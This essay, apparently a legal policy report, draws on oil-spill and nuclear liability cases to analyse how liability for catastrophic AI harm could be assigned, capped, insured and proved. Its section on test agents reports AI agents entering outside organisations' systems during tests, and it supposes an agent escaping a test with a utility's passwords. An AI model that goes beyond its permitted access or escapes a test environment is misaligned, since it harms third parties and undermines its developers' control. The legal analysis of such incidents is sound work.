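The EU Court of Justice ruled on the case, *Commune de Mesquer* (C-188/07), in June 2008. It held that heavy fuel oil sold as fuel is a product, not waste. The oil becomes waste once it has leaked into the sea and mixed with water and sediment, because nobody can then use it without processing it first. The shipowner is the obvious holder of that waste, because it possessed the oil just before the spill. But a national court may also treat the company that sold the oil and chartered the ship as a previous holder if it contributed to the risk of a spill, for example by choosing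 an unsuitable ship.

The Court also held that EU countries may apply the liability caps in the oil treaties. But if those caps leave part of the disposal cost unpaid, national law must make the producer of the oil pay the rest, provided that its conduct contributed to the risk of a spill. The Cour de cassation sent Mesquer's case back to a lower court on this basis in December 2008.

*Mesquer* goes further than the criminal judgment on fault. Total lost its protection in the criminal case because the court found it reckless, whereas under *Mesquer* a poor choice of ship may be enough to make a company liable. *Mesquer* applies to fewer losses, however, because waste law covers cleanup costs but not a hotel's lost business.

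### Spain's judgment against the insurer

Spain also used a criminal case. In January 2016, the Spanish Supreme Court convicted the Prestige's Greek master of the environmental offence, reversing a lower court's acquittal. According to IOPC Funds (2016), the court held the shipowner liable without any cap, the owner's insurer, the London Club, liable up to the US$1 billion limit of its policy, and the 1992 Fund liable only up to the treaty limit.

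The ruling on the insurer is the hardest to reconcile with the Civil Liability Convention, which lets an insurer rely on the cap even when the owner has lost the right to do so. On that reading, the Club owed only the €22.8 million it had already deposited with the court.

In December 2018 the Supreme Court fixed the damages at more than €1.5 billion, payable to Spain, France, the Galician authorities and 269 other claimants (Insurance Journal, 2018). Corrections in early 2019 reduced the award to €1,439 million, of which €885 million was for pollution damage and €554 million was for harm to the environment itself and moral damage (distress and other non-financial losses). The court accepted that the Fund owed nothing towards the €554 million, but held the Club liable for both parts, up to the policy limit.

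### The suits against the American Bureau of Shipping

The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) had classified the Prestige, as RINA had classified the Erika. Spain sued ABS in New York for all the damage, arguing that ABS inspectors had missed corrosion and defective materials. In August 2012 a federal appeals court dismissed the case for insufficient evidence that ABS had been reckless, and Spain did not appeal.

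France sued ABS in Bordeaux in April 2010, and the 1992 Fund did the same in October 2012. ABS argued that it shared the sovereign immunity of the Bahamas, where the Prestige was registered. In 2019 the Cour de cassation rejected this argument in the French state's case. It held that a classification society may share a state's immunity when it issues official certificates on the state's behalf, but not when it classifies a ship for the owner.

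ABS also relied on the Erika judgment, arguing that if Article III(4) covers classification societies, the convention's time limits protect them too, so nobody may sue more than six years after the spill. In February 2025 the Bordeaux court accepted that the time limit applied and dismissed both claims as too late. Both claimants have appealed.

The Fund is arguing for a narrower channel than the Erika judgment allowed. It says Article III(4) protects people who do the kind of work a pilot or crew member does on board, whereas a classification society inspects the ship for its owner. On this view, ordinary French law governs the claim and gives claimants ten years to bring it. Member states supported the appeal partly to protect the "integrity of the international regime", according to Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds* (2025).

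The Fund's reading fits the text better, since the convention expressly preserves recourse against third parties. But winning the appeal would only allow the court to start considering whether ABS was negligent. Because of the American judgment, the Fund has also had to drop the part of its claim for payments in Spain, leaving only €14.4 million in dispute.

### The fight in London

Above the treaty cap, Spain and France had to rely on the Club's policy, and two of its clauses worked against them. One required all disputes to be arbitrated in London. The other, known as "pay to be paid", meant the Club owed nothing until the shipowner had paid the victims. An insolvent owner can't pay them, so the clause frees the insurer from paying when victims most need the insurance. Neither clause matters for claims up to the cap, because the convention lets victims claim directly against the insurer.

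In 2013 an arbitrator in London ruled that Spain and France had to arbitrate any claims under the policy, and that the Club owed them nothing unless the owner paid first. The Spanish courts continued anyway, and in March 2019 the provincial court in A Coruña allowed the states to enforce €855 million against the Club. Spain asked the English courts to recognise the judgment under the EU rules that still applied in Britain.

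The EU Court of Justice sided with Spain in June 2022, ruling that the proceedings in Britain could not block recognition, according to Insurance Insider's *EU court sides with Spanish authorities over Prestige oil spill*. The English High Court read that ruling narrowly. According to the UK Supreme Court's case summary, *The Kingdom of Spain (Appellant) v The London Steam-Ship Owners' Mutual Insurance*, the High Court judge thought the EU court had decided only that an earlier court judgment could not block recognition on grounds of public policy, not whether an arbitration award could. The judge held that this award did. The Court of Appeal agreed in December 2024. In May 2025 the UK Supreme Court refused to hear Spain's appeal because it had no jurisdiction, which ended the attempt to collect the €855 million in England.

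Meanwhile, the Club had begun new arbitrations, and in early 2023 the arbitrators ordered both states to compensate it because they had sued in court instead of arbitrating. The Court of Appeal set those orders aside. Atlántico's *El Supremo británico reconoce el derecho de la aseguradora del Prestige* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court reversed that decision on 28 October 2026 and held that the Club may recover compensation, though it fixed no amount. The court reasoned that a third party who takes the benefit of a contract must accept its burdens.

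Spain has spent more than a decade fighting over the Club's insurance policy and may end up paying the Club compensation. According to González (2026), in *Vuelve el bumerán del Prestige*, the Club wants the compensation mainly to protect itself if Spain or France pursues it again in another country. For example, if Spain seized €100 million of the Club's assets abroad, arbitrators might order Spain to repay the same sum. Law360's *Insurers Gain Route To 'Neutralize' Hostile Foreign Judgments* treats the ruling as a gain for London insurers generally.

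### Did the courts break the bargain?

Two days after the Erika judgment, the Institut Français de la Mer's *Arrêt Erika* (2012) complained that the court had given a "very French" reading of international law. The complaint has some merit, because oil companies pay for the Fund's layer of compensation and charterers expect protection from lawsuits in return. If a court can relabel negligence as recklessness after a bad enough spill, charterers lose that protection when they most need it.

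The other view is that the courts repaired the bargain, because the treaties promised adequate compensation but did not provide enough money to pay it. The convention itself contains the recklessness exception. Total also had more control over the risk than most parties Article III(4) protects, since it could have refused to hire the ship.

The Erika judgment is closer to a repair of the regime, though the court stretched the convention's wording to reach it. The convention requires actual knowledge that damage would probably result, and the appeal court had found that Total lacked it. But the ruling left the insurer's cap and the Fund's limit unchanged, and it made Total pay for choosing the ship carelessly. The regime did not break down afterward, and oil companies have kept paying nearly all their contributions to the Fund.

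The Spanish judgment denied the London Club a protection that the treaty expressly gives insurers, who price their cover on the assumption that the cap will hold. It has also failed to provide compensation, since Spain has collected none of the €855 million. The difference in results between the Erika and Prestige cases has less to do with the quality of the legal arguments than with where the defendants kept their assets. Total was a French company with a reputation to protect in France, while the Club was in London with an arbitration clause. Britain had faced the same problem with the owner of the Torrey Canyon.

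### What the 2003 reform changed

The reform began in response to the Erika spill and became urgent after the Prestige. In December 2000 the European Commission proposed a separate fund for European waters that would have raised compensation to €1 billion per spill. Members of the worldwide system feared that a regional fund would split it. They had already begun to act in October 2000, when the IMO's legal committee approved the increase in caps and limits. The increase took effect in November 2003, too late to apply to the Prestige spill a year earlier.

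Governments had also been drafting the Supplementary Fund. They adopted it in May 2003, when it looked as though Prestige victims might receive only 15 per cent compensation. It began operating in March 2005, and the Commission's proposal went no further.

With the new fund, those victims would have recovered over 80 per cent of their accepted losses instead of 15. The fund's limit of 750 million SDR comes to about €950 million at the rate used for the Prestige, and the final payment level implies accepted losses of somewhat more than €1.1 billion.

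But oil receivers pay nearly all of the extra money. The shipowner's liability cap for a ship the size of the Prestige rose from 18.9 million to 28.4 million SDR, less than 4 per cent of the new total. Owners of poorly maintained ships therefore risk paying little more under the treaty than before, although voluntary agreements now shift some of the cost back to shipowners.

Governments also left Article III(4) unchanged. A working group considered wider changes to the conventions, but the Fund's members abandoned that work in 2005. The text still does not specify whether a classification society is on the protected list, or how much an oil company must know about a ship's poor condition before hiring it counts as reckless. More than twenty years after the Prestige sank, the French courts are still deciding whether the convention covers ABS.

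## Choosing the liable party for frontier AI

An AI treaty would have more roles to sort out than the oil treaties do, and one company often fills several of them.

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model. A software company fine-tunes it (trains it further) on engineering data and sells the result as an assistant for running electricity grids. A utility deploys the assistant on a cloud company's computers. An engineer at the utility tells the assistant to cut costs overnight, and by morning it has blacked out parts of two countries.

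### Who is in the position of a reactor operator?

In the AI industry, "operator" often means the firm that deploys a model, and the developer is more like a reactor's designer. A treaty that copied the nuclear roles directly would therefore make a power utility liable for a blackout caused by a model it deployed, and give the model's developer immunity. The nuclear treaties make the plant's operator liable because it controls the hazard, understands it and can insure against it. Copying them would be a bad rule for AI because a utility that rents access to a model controls the hazard only partly and understands very little of it.

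The developer keeps much more control than a reactor designer does. When customers use a model online, the developer can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, correct a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model. It also knows how it trained the model and which tests went badly. But customers decide where to use the model. The utility chose to connect the assistant to the grid, and could have required an engineer to approve each shutdown.

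*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) cites economic studies finding that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply. Deployers can do less as models act more independently and as developers' advantage in information grows. The studies dealt with ordinary harms, such as medical errors, and Trout extends their finding to catastrophes without separate evidence. The extension is convincing if the model did something nobody downstream could have foreseen, but less so if the deployer skipped an obvious manual check. Trout also mentions a proposal to treat an autonomous model like an employee, whose employer is liable for its mistakes. This leaves open which party is liable, because the deployer directs the model's work but the developer trained it.

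None of the other parties is a better candidate. The software company understands its own changes but not the original training. The cloud company could probably pay and can switch off the machines, but it normally knows little about what its customers' models do. The engineer chose the task but could pay for almost none of the damage.

Ability to pay is another reason to choose the developer. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, points out that many downstream firms are startups or small businesses, some in poorer countries, and may be unable to absorb a large loss. The biggest developers can absorb much larger losses, though not the cost of the worst disasters.

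### One developer, up to a cap

Trout would make the developer of a frontier model the only party liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define these events by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat or the people and property affected. Liability would be strict, though a developer could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the loss or failed to limit it. The developer would have to carry insurance, and its liability would be capped well above what it could pay from its own assets.

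Trout argues for exclusive liability on the nuclear industry's grounds that it reduces litigation and increases insurance capacity. The insurance argument is no stronger for AI than for reactors, because joint cover would also work. Trout draws most on the Price-Anderson Act, but that law relies on joint cover, so Trout's exclusive liability is closer to the Paris Convention than to it.

Under exclusive liability, the definition of a Critical AI Occurrence also determines whom victims can sue. If the blackout qualifies, they can sue only the developer. If it doesn't, ordinary tort law applies, and the utility may be the better defendant. Victims need to know which rule applies before they sue, so an official body should have to decide this quickly, as the American nuclear regulator does for an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence".

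### Several developers, without a cap

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published a model bill for American states called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH bill. The bill declares the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. American courts have long imposed strict liability for such activities, and the usual example is blasting. The bill applies only to harm above high thresholds, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage.

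Section 3 defines a frontier developer as a company that has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. It also includes companies under common control with the developer if they manage the development work day to day, so a developer cannot escape liability by leaving the risk with a subsidiary that has little money. Austria's nuclear law also prevents this. But outsiders often cannot tell how much computation a company has used. A public register of frontier developers would help victims, as the ship register does after an oil spill, but the bill does not create one.

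Section 5 makes all the frontier developers that contributed to a model jointly liable. Suppose the blackout causes $2 billion of damage, and the software company that fine-tuned the model is itself a frontier developer. A court puts 70 per cent of the responsibility on the original developer and 30 per cent on the software company. Victims can collect the whole $2 billion from either company without waiting for the two to finish arguing over the percentages, which may take years. If the software company pays, it can then claim $1.4 billion from the original developer, but must bear that loss itself if the original developer is bankrupt.

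The software company is more likely to be too small to count as a frontier developer, in which case Section 6 exempts it, along with deployers, cloud hosts, distributors, users and universities. The Future of Life Institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), calls these parties "exempt", but they are exempt only from liability under the Act. Sections 6 and 8 preserve every other claim, so victims of the blackout could still sue the utility for negligence.

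The ARCH bill has no liability cap, so these provisions don't undermine one, as section 46 of India's 2010 nuclear law does. But downstream firms would still need their own insurance. The bill also doesn't require developers to hold insurance, and a victim could win a judgment for more than the company is worth.

The ARCH bill is also stricter about contracts than the nuclear treaties, which allow recourse clauses. Section 7 voids any clause that makes a downstream firm reimburse a frontier developer for liability under the Act. The institute argues that developers use such clauses to push liability onto firms with little ability to test the model. This is a fair reason to protect a startup, but a weaker one to protect a large utility that broke its agreement to keep an engineer in charge.

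### Damages for a disaster that has not happened

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that no court can make a company pay for a catastrophe that destroys the company or the courts. He therefore proposes strict liability combined with punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. Courts would award these damages after a smaller accident that could have been much worse. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement in these cases.

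Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage for which nobody could collect compensation. The expected cost is $1 billion. If the same flaw has a 1 in 10 chance of first causing a smaller accident that victims can sue over, a punitive award of $10 billion for that accident would make the developer face the full expected cost in advance.

The nuclear and oil treaties have no equivalent, since they compensate only actual losses and the cost of preventing them. Weil's proposal deals with the worst risks more directly than a capped scheme can, but it requires courts to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If the true chance of disaster were 1 in 100,000, the right award would be $1 billion, and expert witnesses could easily disagree by more than that. Weil also favours compulsory insurance, but insurers would struggle to price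 awards that depend on such estimates.

| | Who is liable | Cap | Can victims sue others? | Compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Convention | Plant operator | Usually | Hardly ever | Yes |
| Trout | Model developer | Yes | No | Yes |
| ARCH bill | Frontier developers, jointly | No | Yes, under other laws | No |
| Weil | Firms that train or deploy advanced AI | No | Yes | Yes |

### The bills in Congress

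In 2025, California legislators left liability out of the successor to SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes the new bill's sponsor, Senator Wiener, ending an announcement with "No liability". In 2026, several members of Congress were proposing liability for AI.

The most ambitious proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous release. Such inspection can partly replace the incentive to take care that a liability cap or immunity removes. The ARCH bill instead relies on lawsuits, and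 civil actions by state attorneys general, to make developers careful.

The sponsors describe the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A state could therefore probably pass the ARCH bill as well.

*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would impose civil and criminal liability for hacking on both the developers and the operators of AI agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

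### A user who means harm

The institute's example of catastrophic harm is a model that helps someone develop a biological weapon. The user is plainly to blame but can't compensate thousands of victims, so the question is whether the developer should pay.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI developer should be liable when others use its model to cause harm, because a nuclear operator is liable for harm by third parties if its security was inadequate. The nuclear treaties are stricter than that, since they make an operator liable for sabotage even if its security was excellent. An AI developer has less excuse than a reactor operator in one respect, because the wrongdoer is often its own customer. If the user worked through the developer's online service, the developer could have noticed the misuse and refused to help. The case for liability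 is weaker if the model added little to what the user could have found in a library, but that objection concerns causation, not the choice of liable party.

The ARCH bill needs a clearer rule on whether developers are liable when criminals misuse their models. It makes developers liable for catastrophic harm "caused by" a frontier model, and section 4 bars the defence that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. It does not bar the defence that a human criminal was the real cause, which a developer's lawyers would certainly try. The SAFE AI Act's reference to unintended actions could cause a similar dispute, because when a model helps a poisoner, the user intended that result but the developer did not.

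Trout's rule has the opposite defect because, read literally, exclusive liability protects the malicious user from victims' claims. An AI law should at least give the operator the Paris Convention's right of recourse against an individual who meant to cause the damage. It could also safely let victims sue that individual directly, since nobody needs to preserve insurance cover for deliberate crime.

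### An open-weight model altered by strangers

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run a copy. Others can then fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards and share the altered version. The developer can no longer monitor users, correct faults or withdraw the model, so its position is much closer to that of a reactor designer after the reactor is delivered.

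The 1959 Harvard report's case for releasing suppliers from liability after delivery fails for models with published weights, because there may be no operator to take on that liability. The people who altered the model may be anonymous, and hardly any of them could pay damages. The developer also knew that publishing the weights was irreversible, so it is reasonable to hold it liable for that decision.

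Under a special rule in the ARCH bill, a developer that releases a model's weights is strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any use of the model, or of a version derived from it, within five years. It is unclear from the bill whether this replaces the general rule, which has no foreseeability test or five-year limit. If it does, a developer that gives up control of its model has narrower liability than one that keeps it. A developer could reasonably object to paying indefinitely for harm from a model it can't recall. A fixed period alone would address this more simply, because a foreseeability test brings back the arguments about what the developer should have known that strict liability is meant to avoid.

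The bill also exempts third parties who removed the safeguards, unless they are frontier developers, though victims can sue them under other laws. Trout has no separate rule for open weights, so exclusive liability would protect these third parties completely. That protection is hard to defend for a company that strips out safeguards and sells the result. Making protection from lawsuits depend on leaving the safeguards in place would give such a company a reason to be careful. The original developer should also be able to recover part of its payment from any company that wasn't careful.

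### Test agents that entered outside systems

In 2026, AI agents entered the computer systems of outside organisations during developers' tests. Anthropic described four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The tests were supposed to be isolated, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

The AI accidents that most resemble a reactor accident are those in which the developer built the model, ran it and chose its task, with no customer involved. Once a company confirms such an incident, a victim knows whom to sue, and every proposal would make the developer liable. If the accident happened during a test that a contractor had set up badly, the contractor would be immune under Trout's rule but could be sued for negligence under the ARCH bill.

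The proposals differ more on whether they would apply at all. The ARCH bill covers unreleased models, but damage on this scale falls far below its thresholds, so victims would have to rely on ordinary law. Trout's definition includes near misses, so someone would have to decide whether an incident could "easily" have become a catastrophe. The SAFE AI Act's rule on unintended actions fits these incidents best, and Jacobs cites models breaking out of test environments as a reason for the bill. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators also want to give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

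They are also good test cases for Weil's argument. If the actual damage is small, compensation alone gives a rich company little reason to change its testing. Punitive damages would give it more reason, if a court could estimate how much worse the incident might have been.

### Tran's doubts about the nuclear model

Tran accepts that the nuclear treaties offer useful ideas but doubts that lawmakers can apply the treaties' channeling system to AI. Reactors are large facilities whose owners can carry a big risk, while AI involves many firms whose contributions are hard to trace. Tran thinks finding the right party to hold liable may be close to "practically infeasible".

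This objection is strong against making deployers liable but much weaker against making developers liable, because few companies train frontier models and most of them are large. Untraceable contributions are a reason to channel liability. If nobody can work out how much of the blackout was due to the training, the fine-tuning or the utility's settings, victims are better off with one defendant who must pay regardless. The objection is strongest for open-weight models that strangers have altered repeatedly or combined, since victims may not be able to tell which original model was involved.

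Tran also worries that negligent parties escape liability when all of it falls on one company. Germany and Austria raised the same objection when governments drafted the Paris Convention. Under Austria's later solution, which would suit AI reasonably well, deployers, hosts and fine-tuners would be immune only while victims could sue the developer and the developer could pay. To keep deployers careful, the law should let the developer recover a significant sum from a large deployer that ignored the developer's written safety conditions. The ARCH bill currently forbids this.

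Tran's question about whether strict liability makes sense for risks that developers can neither predict nor prevent is harder to answer. Strict liability would still compensate victims and give a company a reason to delay a model it doesn't understand. Tran fears that effect on an industry that governments consider strategically important. How serious a drawback it is depends on how dangerous one thinks the models are.

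### What would need a treaty

All of these proposals are for national or state law. Trout bases the argument mainly on American nuclear law, the ARCH bill is for individual states, and the SAFE AI Act would be a federal statute. American judges could make Weil's changes without a new statute, though he thinks legislation would help.

A country can make developers strictly liable without a treaty, but foreign courts wouldn't have to respect its cap or immunities. If the United States adopted Trout's rule, victims of the blackout in another country could still sue the utility or the software company there, and the court could award more than the American cap. Insurers would then face the open-ended claims that the cap was meant to prevent. Nuclear insurers complained about this problem with national laws in the 1950s. Trout's proposal would therefore need a treaty to work fully across borders,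 though Trout does not propose one.

The ARCH bill depends less on other countries because it has no cap and takes away nobody's right to sue. It applies if harm reaches the state or if anyone there had access to the model. Victims in another country could therefore sue in an American state where the model was available, although courts might refuse a case with so little connection to the state. If the developer had no American assets, victims who won would need a foreign court to enforce the judgment. Tran gives the reverse example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. Local law can probably cover the company, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

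Weil's proposal would be the hardest to put in a treaty because courts in many European countries are reluctant to enforce foreign punitive damages awards. A treaty that made developers strictly liable for compensation and required members to enforce each other's judgments would be much easier to agree on. It could leave claims against deployers to national law at first. Governments would then have to agree on a common immunity only if they also wanted a common cap on liability, which insurers would probably demand.

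## Defining damage, causation and time limits for AI harms

A treaty that names the liable party must also specify which losses count, what a victim has to prove and when a claim lapses. Nuclear and oil lawyers settled these points for substances that contaminate land, water and people, but an AI system can cause a very large loss without any physical damage.

### Lost income and lost data

After Chernobyl, governments found that national laws differed on how to treat losses other than injury and property damage. The IAEA contrasts the loss when contaminated vegetables are seized with lost sales when customers are afraid to buy. A court may find property damage only in the first case.

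The second seller has suffered pure economic loss, meaning lost money without injury or damage to the seller's own property. The 1997 nuclear texts allow some such claims, such as those of fishermen and beach hotels, but the court has to decide how remote a loss can be and still qualify. A fisherman's suppliers also lose sales, and some hotels are far from the contaminated beach. Workers who lose their jobs when a nuclear accident damages a factory can recover only if the court's general law would also compensate them after another kind of accident, such as an oil spill.

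For AI, this question would arise in almost every large claim. An attack that stops a payment system for three days may injure nobody and damage no property, yet thousands of shops would lose income. A treaty limited to injury and property damage would compensate almost none of that loss. But paying for every lost sale could use up the money that injured people need, and businesses can buy their own insurance against interruptions. A reasonable compromise would cover direct customers of the failed service, after a waiting period of perhaps a day, but not those customers' suppliers. Claims for death and injury should be paid first, as they are under the 1997 Vienna Convention.

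The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, is much narrower. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 and treats software, including cloud-based AI systems, as a product. Only individuals can claim. They can recover for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, but not for property used exclusively for work or data used even partly for work. The explanatory recitals in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) add that pure economic loss, privacy breaches and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive would not cover those losses because they are purely financial.

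These limits make sense for faulty consumer goods, and victims keep any claims they have under other laws. But if an AI agent wiped a hospital's patient records, the hospital would have no claim under the directive. The recitals give the risk of too many lawsuits as the reason for excluding work data. That concern is weaker for a convention that applies only to rare, very large incidents, so such a convention should cover all kinds of data.

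### Restoring nature, and paying for precautions

For harm to nature itself, the nuclear and oil treaties cover only the cost of reasonable restoration, which under the 1997 nuclear texts can include introducing an equivalent to what the accident destroyed. Some negotiators wanted to allow compensation even where restoration was impossible, but the IAEA's expert group concluded that the final texts do not cover losses such as spoiled scenery unless someone can show an economic loss. French and Spanish courts allowed broader compensation after the Erika and Prestige oil spills.

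An AI convention would also need a rule on ecological harm, for instance if a model running a chemical plant poisoned a river. The cost of restoring the river is a better measure of damage than the river's value, because courts can check invoices, whereas experts can disagree widely about what a river is worth. The same measure would work for data. If a model destroyed a hospital's records, the developer would pay the reasonable cost of rebuilding them, or nothing if the hospital could restore them free from a backup. The rule is harsh on a laboratory that loses irreplaceable measurements, because it would receive nothing for data it cannot rebuild.

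The nuclear rule on precautions against a grave and imminent threat is a useful precedent for near misses. If a ship carrying nuclear material sinks without releasing radiation, people can recover the cost of reasonable precautions, but businesses cannot claim for customers lost to public fear. A guess that radiation might escape one day is not enough to support a claim. After a false alarm, the court decides whether the response was reasonable given what people knew at the time.

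Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and the developer warns a water company that the agent has the company's passwords. The company could recover the cost of cutting off remote access and running its pumps by hand, even if the agent never used the passwords. A bank could not recover the cost of better security that it bought because models in general were improving. This rule would give the developer little reason to prevent near misses that cost nobody anything. Regulators can deal with those better than a compensation treaty can.

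### Harm just below the threshold

The Future of Life Institute's ARCH bill defines catastrophic harm mainly by its size. An AI model must cause at least one of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of another asset vital to the state;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

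Deaths and injuries can be counted from a single event or added up over twelve months across all of one developer's models. This means a developer can't escape liability just because the deaths its models caused were spread over many small accidents. But the first victims may have to wait most of a year to learn whether the Act applies to them.

A disaster that kills 90 people, injures 450 and destroys $900 million of property meets none of the numerical thresholds. The victims could still sue under ordinary law, but generally without strict liability, which would apply to all of them if ten more people had died. The infrastructure test covers some of these cases, but the bill does not define "significant". It also takes its main definition of critical infrastructure from a federal statute about systems vital to the United States, so a foreign power grid might not count.

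The thresholds also leave unclear what a victim can recover. Anyone "suffering catastrophic harm" may sue, but the 100-death threshold counts harm across many victims. A court would presumably let each victim claim for their own loss, but the bill does not specify whether that includes a shopkeeper's lost income during a blackout.

Nuclear law has no threshold of this kind, so a single contaminated herd is enough for a claim. It doesn't need one because the treaties apply only to certain installations and materials, which rarely harm outsiders. An AI convention does need a threshold, because general-purpose models cause small disputes all the time that don't call for a disaster treaty. Tran cites an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. A fairer threshold would combine all covered losses into one total, count each death and injury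 as a fixed sum, and be set well below $1 billion. Some victims would still fall just short, but a disaster could no longer miss every threshold merely because its harm was a mix of deaths, injuries and other losses.

### What European victims will have to prove

Under the EU directive, victims do not have to prove negligence but, unlike victims of a nuclear accident, they must prove that the product was defective. They must also prove that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, which is hard to judge for a model that answers millions of different questions.

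The directive makes this easier through disclosure and presumptions. Suppose an AI assistant that controls a family's heating overheats the boiler and burns down their house. If the family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, the court can order the company to hand over relevant records, if necessary in a form that outsiders can understand, while protecting trade secrets. The court must presume a defect in any of these cases:

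- the company does not disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

According to the European Union's recitals, the second case includes a product that lacks legally required logging. If the claim is still too complex to prove after disclosure, the family need only show that a defect, or its link to the fire, is likely, and does not have to explain how the model works. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

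Unlike a reactor operator, the company can also defend itself by showing that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may remove this defence for particular kinds of product. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable. Courts will have to reconcile this with the defence, and much of the directive's value against frontier developers depends on how they do so.

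An attacker's involvement does not reduce the company's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a security flaw. Lawyers could argue that weak safeguards are a similar defect, so this rule is clearer than the ARCH bill's rule on criminal misuse.

Testing is a larger gap. A manufacturer is not liable if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service in the EU. If a model escaped from a test in California and damaged a computer in Belgium, its developer could probably use this defence. In October 2026 the Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak called for a liability law that covers testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a centre-right MEP, replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's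 technology policy, also considers the Act sufficient (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). But fines under the Act do not by themselves compensate anyone.

The directive forbids national laws from limiting what a company owes an injured person, which would also complicate a treaty that caps liability. It exempts nuclear accidents covered by a convention that the country has ratified. AI would probably need the same exemption.

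### When the model was one input among many

Investigators can compare oil on a beach with oil from a ship's tanks, and they can measure radiation. Tran classifies nuclear accidents as low-complexity risks with long-lasting effects, and attacks on critical infrastructure as high-complexity risks that need a fast response. Nuclear law is therefore a more useful guide to handling injuries that appear late than to establishing causation when the causes are complex.

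If a criminal attacks a hospital with a model's help, the victims have to show that the model's output contributed to the attack and that the attack would have failed or done less damage without it. The criminal may also have used a stolen password, public software and years of experience.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, which would have helped claimants with a different link, the one between a company's fault and the AI system's output. Courts would have presumed this link if the company had breached a relevant duty of care and the breach had probably influenced the output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. The presumption would have suited someone whom a faulty system had wrongly refused a loan, but not the hospital, whose difficulty is proving that the output caused its damage.

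The proposal's rules on evidence were more useful. If a company had refused to provide evidence about a high-risk AI system, people could have asked a court for it before suing. Claimants could also have asked the court to order the company to preserve it. The new product directive's disclosure rules apply only once a case has begun, and earlier disclosure is left to national law. Early access matters because logs can disappear before a victim knows whom to sue.

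The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, as it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). Poland, which then chaired the Council, was interested in continuing, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* file. The formal notice appeared on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). If EU governments could not agree on these modest rules, a worldwide treaty should not depend on harmonising evidence law in detail.

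The ARCH bill has neither presumptions nor disclosure duties. It excludes developers whose contribution was too remote for any reasonable court to treat as a cause. It divides the cost among the remaining developers according to how much each contributed to the model's capabilities and to the way it was deployed, and how close each developer's actions were to the harm. This helps developers divide the cost among themselves, but does not help a victim who cannot show that any model made a difference.

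Another option is proportional liability, under which a defendant pays a share of the loss equal to the probability that it caused the loss. Suppose 120 people near a reactor develop a cancer, and doctors would have expected 100 cases without it. The chance that the reactor caused any one patient's cancer is one in six. If courts require proof that the reactor more likely than not caused a patient's cancer, no patient wins, and the operator pays nothing for about 20 extra cancers. Under proportional liability, each patient receives a sixth of their loss.

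AI cases lack a figure like those 100 expected cancers, because nobody knows how many attacks of a given kind would have succeeded without a model. Experts hired by each side would give very different estimates. Logs would narrow the dispute by showing whether the model wrote the key code or only fixed typos in it. A convention should therefore require developers to keep logs, and presume causation against those that don't. Keeping every conversation for decades would create a serious privacy problem, so developers could be required to keep all sessions for a few months and suspicious ones for ten years.

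None of this works well for published weights, because the developer has no logs of what people do with the model on their own computers. If investigators find the model on the attacker's machine, a presumption against the developer is defensible, because the developer chose to give up the ability to keep records. No rule of proof will help the victim if investigators find no trace of the model.

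### When the clock starts

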